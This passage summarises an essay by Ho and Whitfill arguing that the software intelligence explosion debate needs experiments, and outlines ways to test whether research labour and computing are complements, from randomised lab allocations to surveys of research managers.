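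Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and computing research teams get and compare their progress, or use AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling either alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, the two are complements, and a large supply of AI researchers would soon have to wait for chips.
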